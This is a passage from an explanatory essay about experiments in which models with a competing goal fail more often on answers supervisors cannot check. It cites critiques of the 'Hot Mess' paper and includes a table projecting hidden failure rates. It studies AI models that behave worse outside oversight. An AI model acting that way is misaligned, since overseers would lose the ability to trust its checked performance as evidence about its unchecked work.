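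Critics also dispute how far the measurements support conclusions about more capable models. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that larger models were equally or more consistent in most of the experiments. RobertM also objects that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost entirely incoherent, even though it rarely makes mistakes. The deception score has the same weakness, because it is also a share rather than a frequency. A member of the "Hot Mess" paper's team agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence.

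*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly end in a wider variety of answers than a short one. If so, the result on reasoning length could reflect a property of the questions rather than of the models.

### A warning without a number

There is reason to take the trend seriously whatever the shape of the curve. Suppose a supervisor can judge 40% of a student's answers and finds that a second goal has spoiled 0.1% of those. The experiments give good reason to doubt that the rate is as low among the other 60%, because students lost answers more often in the unchecked region than elsewhere. Nothing about the cause seems peculiar to small models, since training with several goals is normal practice and people's labels are least reliable on the hardest cases.

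How much worse the hidden cases would be is another matter.

| Failure rate in the hidden cases, relative to the visible ones | Where the figure comes from | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same | Assumption of no selectivity | 0.10% |
| 3 times | Estimate under implicit conflict | 0.22% |
| 7 times | Highest estimate under explicit conflict | 0.46% |
| 50 times | Invented, if selectivity kept rising with the gap | 3.04% |

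A company might accept 0.22% for a chatbot and reject 3% for almost any use. The experiments don't show which row would apply to a superhuman student, and better tools or a different form of supervision could also change the 40%. The experiments do support the precaution that a low error rate on answers people can check should not, by itself, count as evidence about answers they can't check.
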